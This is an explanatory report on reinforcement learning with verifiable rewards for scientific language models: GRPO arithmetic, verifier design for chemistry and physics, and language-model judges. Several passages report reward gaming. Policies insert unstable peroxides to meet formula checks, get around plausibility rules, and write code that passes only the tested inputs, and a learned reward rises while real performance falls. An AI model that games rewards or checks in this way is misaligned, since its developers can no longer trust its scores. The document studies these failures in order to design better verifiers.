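# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for scientific language models, and how partial credit is gamed

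## Learning from examples and learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model answers each question several times, the program scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes answers like the accepted ones more probable. Developers first applied it to mathematics and programming, where comparing a final number or running software tests takes little computation. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, adds formal proofs, tools and agent environments to the list. Many scientific questions also suit the method. Finding a molecule that meets every requirement of a question may be hard, but a program can confirm almost instantly that a proposed molecule contains the right atoms. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, relied on this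 difference when they trained a model called ether0 on 640,730 chemistry problems.

RLVR comes late in a model's training. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text (pre-training), then usually train it on worked examples, and then train it on checked answers.

### A language model as a policy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few characters of a chemical name. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to any prompt.

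Reinforcement learning has a name for such an object. A policy assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training after the pre-training stage, points out how much simpler the setting is for language models than for robots or games. The prompt is the situation, the complete answer counts as one action, and the episode usually ends there with a single reward for the whole answer. (Models that call tools halfway through an answer complicate this picture somewhat.)

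### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to reproduce example answers token by token. For a prompt x and an example answer y with T tokens, the loss is the average negative log-probability of the example's tokens:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, and the sum runs over the tokens t = 1 to T. Suppose the answer to a question is ethanol, which is written CCO in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as text. If the model treats this as three tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their mean, about 1.03. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and here the badly predicted O contributes most to the adjustment.

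Learning from examples is an efficient way to teach a format, a vocabulary or a style of reasoning, but the loss measures agreement with the example rather than correctness. If the example writes ethanol as CCO, a model that puts nearly all its probability on OCC gets a high loss, even though OCC is the same molecule written from the other end. The loss also doesn't depend on how the model distributes the remaining probability. If the model gives the target token O a probability of 0.1, the penalty for that token is 2.30 whether the other 0.9 is on a chemically sensible alternative or on gibberish.

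SFT also needs a person or another model to supply the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) proposed trying to train without SFT, partly because human examples are expensive to collect and imitating them might keep a model from finding better ways to reason.

### Sampling, checking and updating

RLVR replaces the example answer with a verifier, a procedure that automatically checks an answer and returns a score. The most common score is an exact-match reward, which is 1 if the answer equals the reference after normalisation (removing differences of notation) and 0 otherwise. Verifiers for scientific answers can be much more elaborate, but the training loop is the same. The policy generates answers, the verifier scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy, which then generates the next batch.

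Most of the work in this report uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a simpler version of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and uses that prediction to judge whether an answer did better than expected. GRPO drops the second network and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question.

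A GRPO step starts by sampling a group of G answers to one question and scoring them, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the group's rewards. Suppose G is 4 and the verifier accepts only the first answer, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three.

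This arithmetic gives rare successes a lot of weight. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the group's answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of √((1−p)/p), which is 3.87 when one answer in sixteen is right and 0.26 when fifteen are. The absolute size of the reward also cancels out. Rewards of 0.5, 0, 0, 0 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0, which has some bearing on whether partly right answers should get any reward.

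Every part of an answer also gets the same advantage. If a chain of reasoning contains a mistake but ends in the right molecule, the mistake gets the same +1.73 as the rest.

Next comes the update itself, and GRPO takes from PPO a device for keeping it small. For each token, let ρ be the probability under the policy as it now stands, divided by the probability under the policy that generated the answer. The algorithm maximises

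min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A)

where clip forces ρ into the range from 1−ε to 1+ε. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) uses a typical ε of 0.2. With a positive advantage, the incentive to raise a token's probability then vanishes once the probability has grown by 20 per cent. With a negative one, the incentive to lower it vanishes after a fall of 20 per cent. Clipping only matters when the algorithm makes several updates from one batch of answers. In *DeepSeekMath* the policy took a single update per batch, so ρ was 1 and the clip had no effect. *DeepSeek-R1* split each batch of 8,192 answers into 16 parts and, in one stage, set ε to 10, which is barely a limit at all. Its explanation was that a low value cuts off the learning signal for many tokens, while a high one risks instability.

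A last term penalises drift from a reference model, which is often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. For each token, GRPO estimates the drift as

D = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

with π_ref the reference model's probability for the token and π the policy's. D is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise; if the policy has doubled a token's probability, D is 0.19. This is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The algorithm subtracts β times D from the objective, and developers disagree widely about β. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) uses 0.03 and keeps the SFT model as its anchor, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

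### Groups that teach nothing

If the verifier rejects all four answers, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0. Each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. The same happens if it accepts all four. The standard deviation is also 0 in both cases, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Questions that are far too hard for the model, or that it has already mastered, produce these zero-advantage groups, which take as much computing time as any other group but give the policy no learning signal from the reward.

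If each answer is independently right with probability p, a group of G answers has zero advantage with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. At a success rate of 1 per cent, this happens in 96 per cent of groups of 4, 85 per cent of groups of 16 and 53 per cent of groups of 64. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, *DeepSeek-R1* 16 and *Clearing the FoG* 4, so training with groups of 4 depends far more on questions of suitable difficulty.

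The problem is severe in chemistry. Narayanan and colleagues found that zero-advantage groups could make up 90 per cent of a batch during ether0's training. One remedy, which *Reasoning Curriculum* adopts for mathematics, is to keep only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Every remaining group then contributes to training, but sampling the discarded ones still takes compute.

### How the two kinds of training compare

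*DeepSeekMath* shows that SFT and GRPO both change the policy by adding up, over tokens, a weight times the direction that makes the token more probable. In SFT, the tokens come from a fixed set of examples and the weight is always 1. In GRPO, the tokens come from the policy's own answers and the weight is the advantage plus a correction from the drift penalty.

Some methods fall between the two. A developer can sample answers from the SFT model, discard the wrong ones and fine-tune on the rest, or do the same with fresh answers from the policy as it changes. *DeepSeekMath* compared these methods on a small mathematics model with 1.3 billion parameters. Fresh answers worked about as well as the SFT model's answers early in training and clearly better later, once the policy had moved away from its starting point. GRPO did better still. The first result is good evidence for training on the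 policy's current answers. The reason for GRPO's advantage is less clear, because it differed from the other methods in two ways. It made wrong answers less likely, and it used graded scores from a learned model instead of simply marking answers right or wrong.

### Verifiers, reward models and reward gaming

Before RLVR, most reinforcement learning on language models used human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, and developers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then trained the policy to score well on the reward model. A reward model can assess tone or helpfulness, which no simple program can do. But it only approximates what people want, and training will push the policy toward answers that it scores too highly.

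*DeepSeek-R1* trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. As the language model trained against it, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces fell. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models and used fixed rules.

This is reward gaming, also called reward hacking, in which the reward rises without the model getting better at the intended task. Training acts only on the reward that the code computes, not on the goal its designers had in mind. The difference is harmless and easy to overlook while both improve, but gaming begins when the reward keeps rising and performance on the goal stalls or gets worse. The model need not be trying to cheat, because GRPO makes any answer that scores above its group's mean more probable, even a defective one.

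A verifier usually narrows the gap between reward and goal but doesn't remove it. A model that guesses on a four-option question passes a quarter of the time, and the update then also reinforces whatever bad reasoning came before the guess. The drift penalty gives some protection by limiting how far the policy can move to increase reward. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained models against verifiers with penalties of different strengths and found that more drift typically meant lower average benchmark scores. They called this overoptimisation, and it occurred even though the rewards were entirely checkable.

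### From finishing step to main stage

*DeepSeekMath*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the GRPO algorithm in February 2024, but its rewards came from a learned reward model. The name RLVR dates from November 2024, when Lambert and colleagues released Tülu 3, a family of open models with a published training recipe. They replaced the reward model with a verification function and used PPO rather than GRPO. They described the method as a simplified form of earlier work and used it only as a last step, on about 30,000 prompts, after SFT and preference training. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 per cent.

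*DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based checks on a much larger scale in January 2025. A first version, R1-Zero, skipped SFT. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. But its answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so the released model, R1, went through SFT both before and after a round of reinforcement learning.

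By late 2026 reinforcement learning used more computing than any other part of building many models. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, compares its computing time with that of pre-training. The ratio was about 5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, more than 1.7 to 1 for Beam, a model of October 2026, and roughly 4 to 1 for Inkling 2 Small, released in November, though the Inkling figure rests on a guess about the number of processors. The lecture also cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning at Anthropic and OpenAI together grow from 5 per cent of computing at the start of 2024 to 55 per cent at the end of 2026. Reinforcement learning's share is almost certainly rising, but none of these figures separates verifiable rewards from other kinds, and processor hours slightly overstate the share because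 much of the time goes on generating answers.

Developers arrange the stages in different ways. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a common pattern in 2026, in which developers train several specialist models, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning in one domain, and merge them into a single model. The merged model generates its own answers and learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities token by token. Microsoft AI (2026) follows a different route with MAI-Thinking-1, emphasizing science, mathematics and code in the training before reinforcement learning, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. The survey describes three specialist runs for this model, one for science and technical subjects, followed by SFT on the specialists' output and a final run. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines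 Lab attributes part of that model's improvement to one large, unified run.

Chemistry researchers adopted the specialist pattern early. In 2025 Narayanan and colleagues trained seven specialists with GRPO, fine-tuned one general model on their correct answers, and then trained that model with GRPO across all tasks. The last round took four days on 384 processors. Experiments can be much smaller than this. A full run in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* cost between 120 and 140 dollars in rented computing, which almost any laboratory that can write a verifier could afford.

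## Writing a verifier for scientific answers

A program can check a scientific answer if someone has recorded the right one, such as the main product of a known reaction, or if the question sets requirements that a computer can test, such as a molecular formula. Many interesting questions meet neither condition. For example, explaining why the number of species in a habitat fell requires weighing evidence, so developers who want to train on such a question usually have to turn it into multiple choice first.

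A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Under GRPO, the effect of either mistake depends on the other rewards in the group. If the policy samples four wrong answers to a hard question and the verifier accepts one, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the accepted answer gets the same advantage, +1.73, that a right answer would have received. If one of the four is right and the verifier rejects it, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. A false negative does more damage on an easy question. If all four answers are right and the verifier rejects one, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, and the rejected answer gets an advantage of −1.73, so the update makes it less likely.

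Random verifier errors mostly slow training. If the verifier rejects a share m of right answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, the average reward is 1 − m for a right answer and f for a wrong one, a gap of 1 − m − f. With both error rates at 10 per cent, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, which still favours right answers. But when right answers are rare, even a fairly good verifier mostly rewards wrong ones. If 1 per cent of the policy's answers are right, only about 8 per cent of the answers this verifier accepts are right. Systematic errors are worse, because a kind of wrong answer that always passes earns as much as a right one, and the policy will learn to produce it.

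The ether0 chemistry tasks use nearly the whole range of scientific verifiers. Narayanan and colleagues report a total of 640,730 problems in the full paper and 577,790 in the abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings, but the rows of their table add up to 631,879. The counts and percentages below use the table's rows.

| ether0 task | Problems | What the verifier requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tasks | 15,849 | The option that the label names |
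| Reaction prediction | 61,205 | The recorded main product |
| Structure from a systematic name | 74,994 | The reference molecule |
| Structure from a description | 54,148 | The reference molecule |
| Molecule from a formula | 18,738 | The right atoms in a plausible structure |
| Molecule from a formula and functional groups | 74,562 | The right atoms and groups in a plausible structure |
| Completing a fragment of SMILES | 74,990 | A valid and plausible molecule |
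| Structure elucidation | 74,164 | Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.7 to the reference |
| Solubility editing | 115,977 | The requested change in predicted solubility, within set constraints |
| Retrosynthesis | 67,252 | Purchasable ingredients and a predicted product equal to the target |

### Matching an option in a multiple-choice question

The strictest verifier compares the policy's chosen option with a label. Narayanan and colleagues used it for properties that no program predicts accurately, such as smell, toxicity and whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain. They had laboratory measurements for some molecules, so they used multiple-choice questions whose answers they could check against those measurements. Multiple-choice questions account for 364 of ether0's 375 subtasks but only 2.5 per cent of its problems.

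Lucky guesses are the obvious false positives. A policy that guesses at random among four options will get at least one of eight answers right in 90 per cent of groups, so even questions it cannot solve usually produce a learning signal. With ten options, the figure falls to 57 per cent. The signal favours the right option, but it also rewards any faulty reasoning that led there.

False negatives often occur because the program can't find the chosen option in a long response. *Mat-Pref* (Leung, Kim and Park, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model before any training and found no readable choice in 82.6 per cent of its responses, mainly because the model ran out of space while still reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning removed the problem. Narayanan and colleagues added markers to ether0's vocabulary to show where an answer begins and ends, and gave no reward to responses that broke the format.

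Otherwise the comparison rarely goes wrong, and the quality of the verifier depends on the labels. Mat-Pref is a set of questions about inorganic crystals, with labels from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of computing how electrons behave in a material. Leung and colleagues took the DFT results from the Materials Project, a public database. One question is which of barium, calcium, lead and cadmium should replace the strontium in strontium titanate (SrTiO₃) to give the most negative formation energy per atom. Formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, and a more negative value usually means a more stable compound. The database gives −3.510 electronvolts (eV) per atom for the calcium compound and −3.470 for the barium one, and the values for lead and cadmium are much less negative, so the label is calcium.

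Leung and colleagues built the set from 103,644 database entries whose computed stability suggested that chemists could make them. They sorted the entries into eleven structure families and discarded those whose atoms they could not assign to sites in the crystal, which left 6,545. They then grouped crystals that differ in a single element, such as CaTiO₃ and BaTiO₃, which both fit the template ?TiO₃. Each group with at least three elements could supply questions about formation energy and band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. Half the questions ask for the best substitution and half for the worst, so a policy can't succeed by learning one fixed ranking of elements.

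The set has 10,837 questions, but only 2,579 are distinct, because the same question can appear with different wrong options. A question stays in the set only if the best two candidates differ by at least 0.02 eV per atom in formation energy or 0.10 eV in band gap. Leung and colleagues concede that some of these margins are smaller than the typical error of DFT, although the margin is more than twice the minimum in 87.5 per cent of questions. In the strontium titanate example, the margin is 0.04 eV per atom. Errors probably cancel in part between such similar compounds, but if the true order were the reverse, the verifier would reject barium, the right answer, and accept calcium, the wrong one. It would repeat the mistake in every version of the question, since all versions share the same right answer and runner-up, and one question can have up to 105 versions.

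Labels can also come from a language model. For *WildSci*, Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 questions in nine disciplines from open-access papers in *Nature Communications*. A model read each paper's text, without figures or tables, and wrote three questions with options, answers and justifications. After filtering, a model reworded the questions to remove giveaway clues and increased the number of options, for instance from four to ten, but no person checked the answers.

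Instead, models tried to answer each question eight times, with an extra option for calling it unanswerable. Liu and colleagues discarded questions that most responses called unanswerable and sorted the rest by how many responses matched the original label. They acknowledged that when most responses agreed on a different option, either the question was hard or the label was wrong. Training on questions where all responses matched the label raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average over three public science tests from 31.8 to 36.3 per cent, and training on those where most did raised it to 35.2 per cent, so the labels were evidently good enough to train on. But voting can't catch an error that the models share, and it tends to remove the questions where the paper is right and the models are wrong, which are arguably the best reason for using papers at all.

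### Matching a molecule or a number

When a question has no answer options, the policy has to write the answer, and a plain string comparison would reject correct answers in an unexpected notation. Exact match therefore starts by normalising the answer. For molecules, the usual tool is RDKit, a free chemistry library. It converts a SMILES string into a graph of atoms and bonds, ranks the atoms by fixed rules, and writes a new string in that order. CCO and OCC both become CCO. Ether0's reaction-prediction verifier normalises both the answer and the recorded product this way, then compares the two strings.

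The developer has to decide how much normalisation should remove. L-alanine and D-alanine are mirror images with different biological roles, and their SMILES strings, C[C@H](N)C(=O)O and C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O, differ by one character. Narayanan and colleagues kept such distinctions. Without them, the verifier would have accepted the wrong mirror image. But keeping them produces false negatives when the policy specifies an arrangement that the database entry doesn't record. Tautomers, which differ in the position of a hydrogen atom, cause a similar problem. The hydrogen moves so readily that a chemist may regard both forms as one substance, but standard normalisation leaves them as two strings.

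A false negative here usually teaches the policy to follow the database's conventions, which does little harm to its knowledge of chemistry. False positives are rare because few wrong molecules match the recorded answer by accident. They require a wrong database entry or a question that reveals its answer. Narayanan and colleagues removed reactions whose recorded product was the same as a starting material, which a policy could have solved by copying that material.

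For numbers the verifier needs a unit conversion and a tolerance. If the reference is 25.0 kilojoules per mole, then 25,000 joules per mole is the same answer and 5.98 kilocalories per mole differs only by rounding. A common rule accepts an answer x against a reference x₀ if

|x − x₀| ≤ τ · |x₀|

With τ at 1 per cent, any answer from 24.75 to 25.25 passes. A policy that uses the right method but rounds too early might get 25.3 and fail. The verifier can also pass an answer reached by the wrong method. At a tenth of the speed of light, the school formula ½mv² gives a kinetic energy only 0.75 per cent below the relativistic value. A policy that uses this formula would pass a question meant to test relativity, and training would reinforce the mistake.

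The strictness of a relative tolerance also depends on the scale. One per cent of 25 °C is a quarter of a degree, while 1 per cent of the same temperature in kelvin (298 K) is about three degrees. On a logarithmic scale such as pH, 1 per cent of pH 10 is 0.1 units, or a 26 per cent error in the concentration of hydrogen ions. Setting a separate tolerance for each quantity avoids most of these problems, though the work is tedious.

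Many physics answers are formulas, and the same formula can be written in different ways. A projectile's range, for example, is v² sin(2θ)/g or, equivalently, 2v² sin θ cos θ/g. A symbolic algebra program such as SymPy can check whether two expressions match by subtracting one from the other and trying to reduce the difference to zero. The verifier in *P1-VL* (2026), a project on physics-olympiad problems, starts with SymPy and hand-written rules. These checks still miss some correct answers, for example when the policy uses a different symbol from the reference, so *P1-VL* adds a language model to catch them.

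### Checking requirements with code

Some questions have thousands of right answers. Asked for a molecule with the formula C₃H₈O₂, a policy could propose propane-1,2-diol (CC(O)CO) or dimethoxymethane (COCOC). A program can check either one by counting its atoms, without a reference answer. Ether0's functional-group task also requires the molecule to contain one to three specified groups, which the verifier detects using RDKit and a related library.

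But CCOOC also has the formula C₃H₈O₂. It is a peroxide, a class of compounds that is often unstable, and Narayanan and colleagues found that policies inserted peroxides just to reach the required number of oxygen atoms. They added a plausibility check. From molecules that chemists are known to have made, they collected every ring system and every atom's surroundings out to two bonds. A proposed molecule passes only if all its ring systems and atom surroundings appear in the collection.

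This rule rejects any molecule with a new ring system, even if the molecule is sensible. Narayanan and colleagues call it relatively conservative and report that it rejected many answers during training on the formula and SMILES-completion tasks. They had also tried hand-written rules, trained models and a standard score of drug-likeness, but policies found ways around all of them, so their choice is understandable. Still, the rule's false negatives are systematic. The policy learns to stay within existing chemistry, which limits a model meant to design molecules.

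In structure elucidation, the question gives a molecule's formula and some background on the organism in which chemists found it, which is rarely enough to determine the structure. Narayanan and colleagues therefore accept any answer with a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.7 to the reference molecule. The verifier lists the small substructures around each atom in both molecules and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either. If the reference has 40 substructures and the answer has 45, with 35 in common, the similarity is 35/(40 + 45 − 35) = 0.7, and the answer just passes.

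An answer that passes the similarity threshold can still have a methyl group on the wrong carbon. It is wrong but earns the full reward, so the policy has no further incentive to find the right position. The verifier also rejects a molecule with a very different skeleton, even if it fits everything the question says. The threshold makes underdetermined questions less unfair, but it also changes the task from identifying a molecule to getting close to it, which affects how ether0's scores on this task should be interpreted.

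In physics, a verifier can test other requirements. The code released with *Physics-R1* (2026) checks that the units in the policy's working are consistent, verifies intermediate equations with SymPy, and penalises violations of energy or momentum conservation. These tests can't replace a check of the final answer. For example, E = mv² has the right units for kinetic energy but lacks the factor of ½. A crude test of energy conservation would also penalise a correct treatment of two cars that collide and stick together, because some of their kinetic energy turns into heat. Adding all the tests to a simple check of the answer raised accuracy on a set of multiple-choice physics questions only from 78.0 to 78.3 per cent.

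### Asking a simulation or a trained predictor

For other questions, the only practical check is to run the answer. In *Quantum Verifiable Rewards for Post-Training Qiskit Code Assistant* (2025), the policy writes programs with Qiskit, a software library for quantum computers. The verifier runs each program against a set of tests on a simulator or on real quantum hardware, and the reward is the percentage of tests that pass. A program that handles only the tested inputs therefore gets the full reward. A correct program can also occasionally fail a test that compares measured frequencies with expected ones, because quantum measurements are random. Repeating the measurement more times makes these failures rarer, and because they are random, they mostly add noise to the training.

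Chemistry has no simulator that quickly and reliably predicts what happens in a flask. Ether0 instead uses trained predictors to help grade answers to 29 per cent of its problems. In solubility editing, the policy must change a given molecule so that its solubility in water rises or falls by a stated amount, such as one unit of log S (a factor of ten). It may also have to preserve the molecule's scaffold or particular functional groups. RDKit can check those requirements, but KDESol, a set of neural networks, predicts the solubility. If KDESol overestimates the effect of some chemical group, every answer that adds the group gets an undeserved advantage, and if it underestimates the effect of another, the policy learns to avoid a change that works.

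In the retrosynthesis task, the model must propose a single reaction that makes a target molecule. The verifier looks up each proposed ingredient in a large catalogue of purchasable molecules, stored as a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that always recognises listed molecules but occasionally accepts an unlisted one. The verifier then gives the ingredients to the Molecular Transformer, a neural network that predicts reaction products, and accepts the answer if the prediction equals the target. Narayanan and colleagues made the targets by applying known types of reaction to molecules from a smaller catalogue, so a solution should exist for each. Checking answers against the larger catalogue lets the verifier give credit for routes they had not thought of.

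The Molecular Transformer scored 64.1 per cent on ether0's own test of reaction prediction, while ether0 reached 70 per cent after training on 46,000 reactions. The policy thus became better at predicting reactions than the network that scores its syntheses. The network probably does better on the retrosynthesis targets, which come from well-understood types of reaction, so these results don't show that a third of its verdicts are wrong. But when the two disagree and the policy is right, the verifier rejects a working synthesis, and training moves the policy toward the network's error. Narayanan and colleagues describe their problems as experimentally grounded, which fits the recorded reactions and measured properties much better than these two tasks, where no experiment has confirmed the verdict on a new answer.

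### Using a language model as judge

Rules can miss correct answers written in a form the developer didn't anticipate. "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" name the same substance, and a biologist may use a species' Latin or common name. A language model can handle such cases by comparing the policy's answer with the reference answer in the context of the question. Small models trained for this include the xVerify family, which *P1-VL* uses as its second check.

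Two benchmarks measure how often such judges agree with human experts. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's responses to 3,989 questions at university or competition level. Experts decided whether each response matched the reference. Their agreement score with one another was between 0.88 and 0.92, so some labels are debatable. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a deliberately harder set of 2,500 responses. The set favours cases on which five language models disagreed, and 30 per cent of the responses are reference answers that a model rewrote in a form meant to be equivalent. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that match the experts'.

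| Benchmark | Judge | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | xVerify, 9 billion parameters | 82.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 | 90.0 |
| VerifyBench | Qwen3-14B, a general model | 85.4 | 97.0 | 92.6 | 84.3 |
| SCI-VerifyBench | xVerify, 8 billion parameters | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| SCI-VerifyBench | GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
| SCI-VerifyBench | SCI-Verifier, 8 billion parameters | 87.6 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 |

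Physics looks nearly solved in the first benchmark but is the hardest subject in the second, where right and wrong answers are equally common and xVerify's accuracy is barely above chance. Much of the difference comes from the rewritten formulas. On rewritten answers in mathematics and physics, even GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored below 50 per cent. SCI-Verifier did much better, but Zheng and colleagues trained it on similar data, so its lead on its own benchmark should be discounted somewhat. It also roughly matched or beat GPT-5 on two benchmarks from other groups. Real training batches also contain many easy cases, so a judge's error rate in practice should usually be lower than the second benchmark suggests.

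Overall accuracy doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes. In Li and colleagues' tests, the xVerify models accepted 94 to 97 per cent of correct chemistry answers but only 54 to 65 per cent of correct mathematics answers. If used to assign rewards in mathematics, they would leave a large share of the policy's correct answers unrewarded. A judge called General-Verifier accepted 93 per cent of correct answers across all subjects, but its accuracy of 79 per cent implies that it also accepted roughly a third of the wrong ones, compared with a little over a tenth for Qwen3-14B.

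Some false positives probably come from responses that derive the right result and then state a different one. The experts marked these responses wrong, but a judge that sees the whole response may accept them because the derivation is right. If training rewards such responses, it gives the policy no incentive to state the final answer correctly. Giving the judge only the final answer removes this risk, but it also removes context that might explain unusual notation.

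Output limits and the wording of instructions also affect how well a judge works. When Li and colleagues limited judges to eight tokens of output, the models that reason before they answer produced no usable verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions, the score of one general model with 30 billion parameters fell from 88.7 to 75.4 per cent on another group's benchmark, while SCI-Verifier lost less than one point. SCI-Verifier achieves this reliability by reasoning, which takes about 490 tokens per verdict, compared with one for xVerify. At that rate, judging a batch of 8,192 answers, the size used for DeepSeek-R1, would take about four million tokens.

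Both groups argue that rules are too brittle for scientific answers, but their main comparisons include only language models, so they support the claim with examples rather than an error rate. Rules also take little compute, give the same verdict every time, and let a developer find out why an answer failed, and an agreement score doesn't measure these advantages.

The way developers combine verifiers affects which answers they reward. *P1-VL* uses its language model to recheck answers that the rules reject, so an answer passes if either check accepts it. Li and colleagues instead recommend a lenient general model followed by a stricter specialised one, with answers having to pass both. Suppose two verifiers err independently, and each accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Accepting answers that pass either verifier lets through 99 per cent of right answers and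 19 per cent of wrong ones. Requiring both lets through 81 per cent and 1 per cent. The average gap in reward between right and wrong answers is 0.8 in both cases. But on a hard question where 1 per cent of the policy's answers are right, 5 per cent of accepted answers are right if passing either verifier is enough, compared with 45 per cent if both are required. Two language models are likely to share some mistakes, so adding a second helps less than this example suggests. Requiring both still seems better for hard questions, provided the policy produces enough right answers that pass both checks.

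## Preparing the model and running the training

GRPO can only reinforce right answers that the policy samples. If the policy gives a right answer with probability 0.01, a group of eight contains at least one only 7.7 per cent of the time. At a probability of 0.001, the figure is 0.8 per cent, and a developer would need about 700 answers to one question for an even chance of getting at least one right. Nearly every group then has zero advantage. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the model on examples first, which raises the probability of a right answer with much less compute than sampling until right answers appear.

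The examples partly teach format. *One Policy Is Enough*, a 2026 paper on answering chemistry questions with software tools, reports that reinforcement learning from the base model was slow to teach it how to write a tool call. A short round of SFT on correct chains of calls helped at least as much as reinforcement learning alone. In work on health records, *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that relatively few SFT examples were enough, even if a language model had written them, because reinforcement learning could refine the reasoning afterwards. But SFT alone is rarely enough. The 4-billion-parameter model in *Logos* (2026), which designs molecules, followed instructions reliably after SFT but could still give atoms an impossible number of bonds. It was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded valid molecules.

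### Latent solvability

In *MiST*, Bran, Xie and colleagues (2025) call a task latently solvable if the model already gives correct answers a non-negligible probability before reinforcement learning. They see reinforcement learning as amplifying those answers, and they name two prerequisites for it to work in chemistry. The model needs symbolic competence, which is the ability to read and write notations such as SMILES, and latent chemical knowledge, meaning that correct answers exist among its less probable outputs.

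To measure symbolic competence, they took 10,000 valid SMILES strings from PubChem, a public database of molecules, and made a corrupted copy of each by deleting about a fifth of its brackets and digits. Phenol, Oc1ccccc1, might become Oc1ccccc, which leaves the ring unclosed. They computed the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to each string. The symbolic competence score is the mean for valid strings minus the mean for corrupted ones, divided by the pooled standard deviation. A score of 0 means that the two means are equal. If both sets of values follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.97 means that a random valid string has a higher value than a random corrupted one about 75 per cent of the time, and a score of 1.74 means 89 per cent. To measure chemical knowledge, they used the same formula to compare true descriptions of molecules with copies in which one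 sentence came from the description of a different molecule.

Bran and colleagues started with two general models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5. They first continued pre-training on 2.9 billion tokens, mostly scientific papers and web pages about chemistry, and inserted the SMILES string after each molecule's name. About 80 million tokens of ordinary web text helped preserve the models' general language ability. They then ran SFT on roughly a billion tokens, including more than three million examples of tasks such as translating systematic names into SMILES, and some reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They call this sequence mid-stage scientific training, or MiST.

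They applied GRPO only after that, in a separate run for each task, with groups of eight and a drift penalty β of 0.04. Each run took 12 hours on 16 processors, or 192 processor-hours. Finding good settings and rewards took about 30,000 processor-hours.

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's percentage accuracy at each stage. The last row gives the result of the GRPO run for each column's task. The model answered directly when translating names and reasoned first on the other tasks.

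| Stage | Symbolic competence | Name to SMILES | Reaction prediction | Reaction naming | Crystal composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.97 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| Continued pre-training | 1.67 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 45.8 |
| SFT | 1.74 | 65.7 | 25.2 | 30.1 | 57.0 |
| GRPO on the task | 0.89 to 1.73 | 65.2 | 29.8 | 63.9 | 73.1 |

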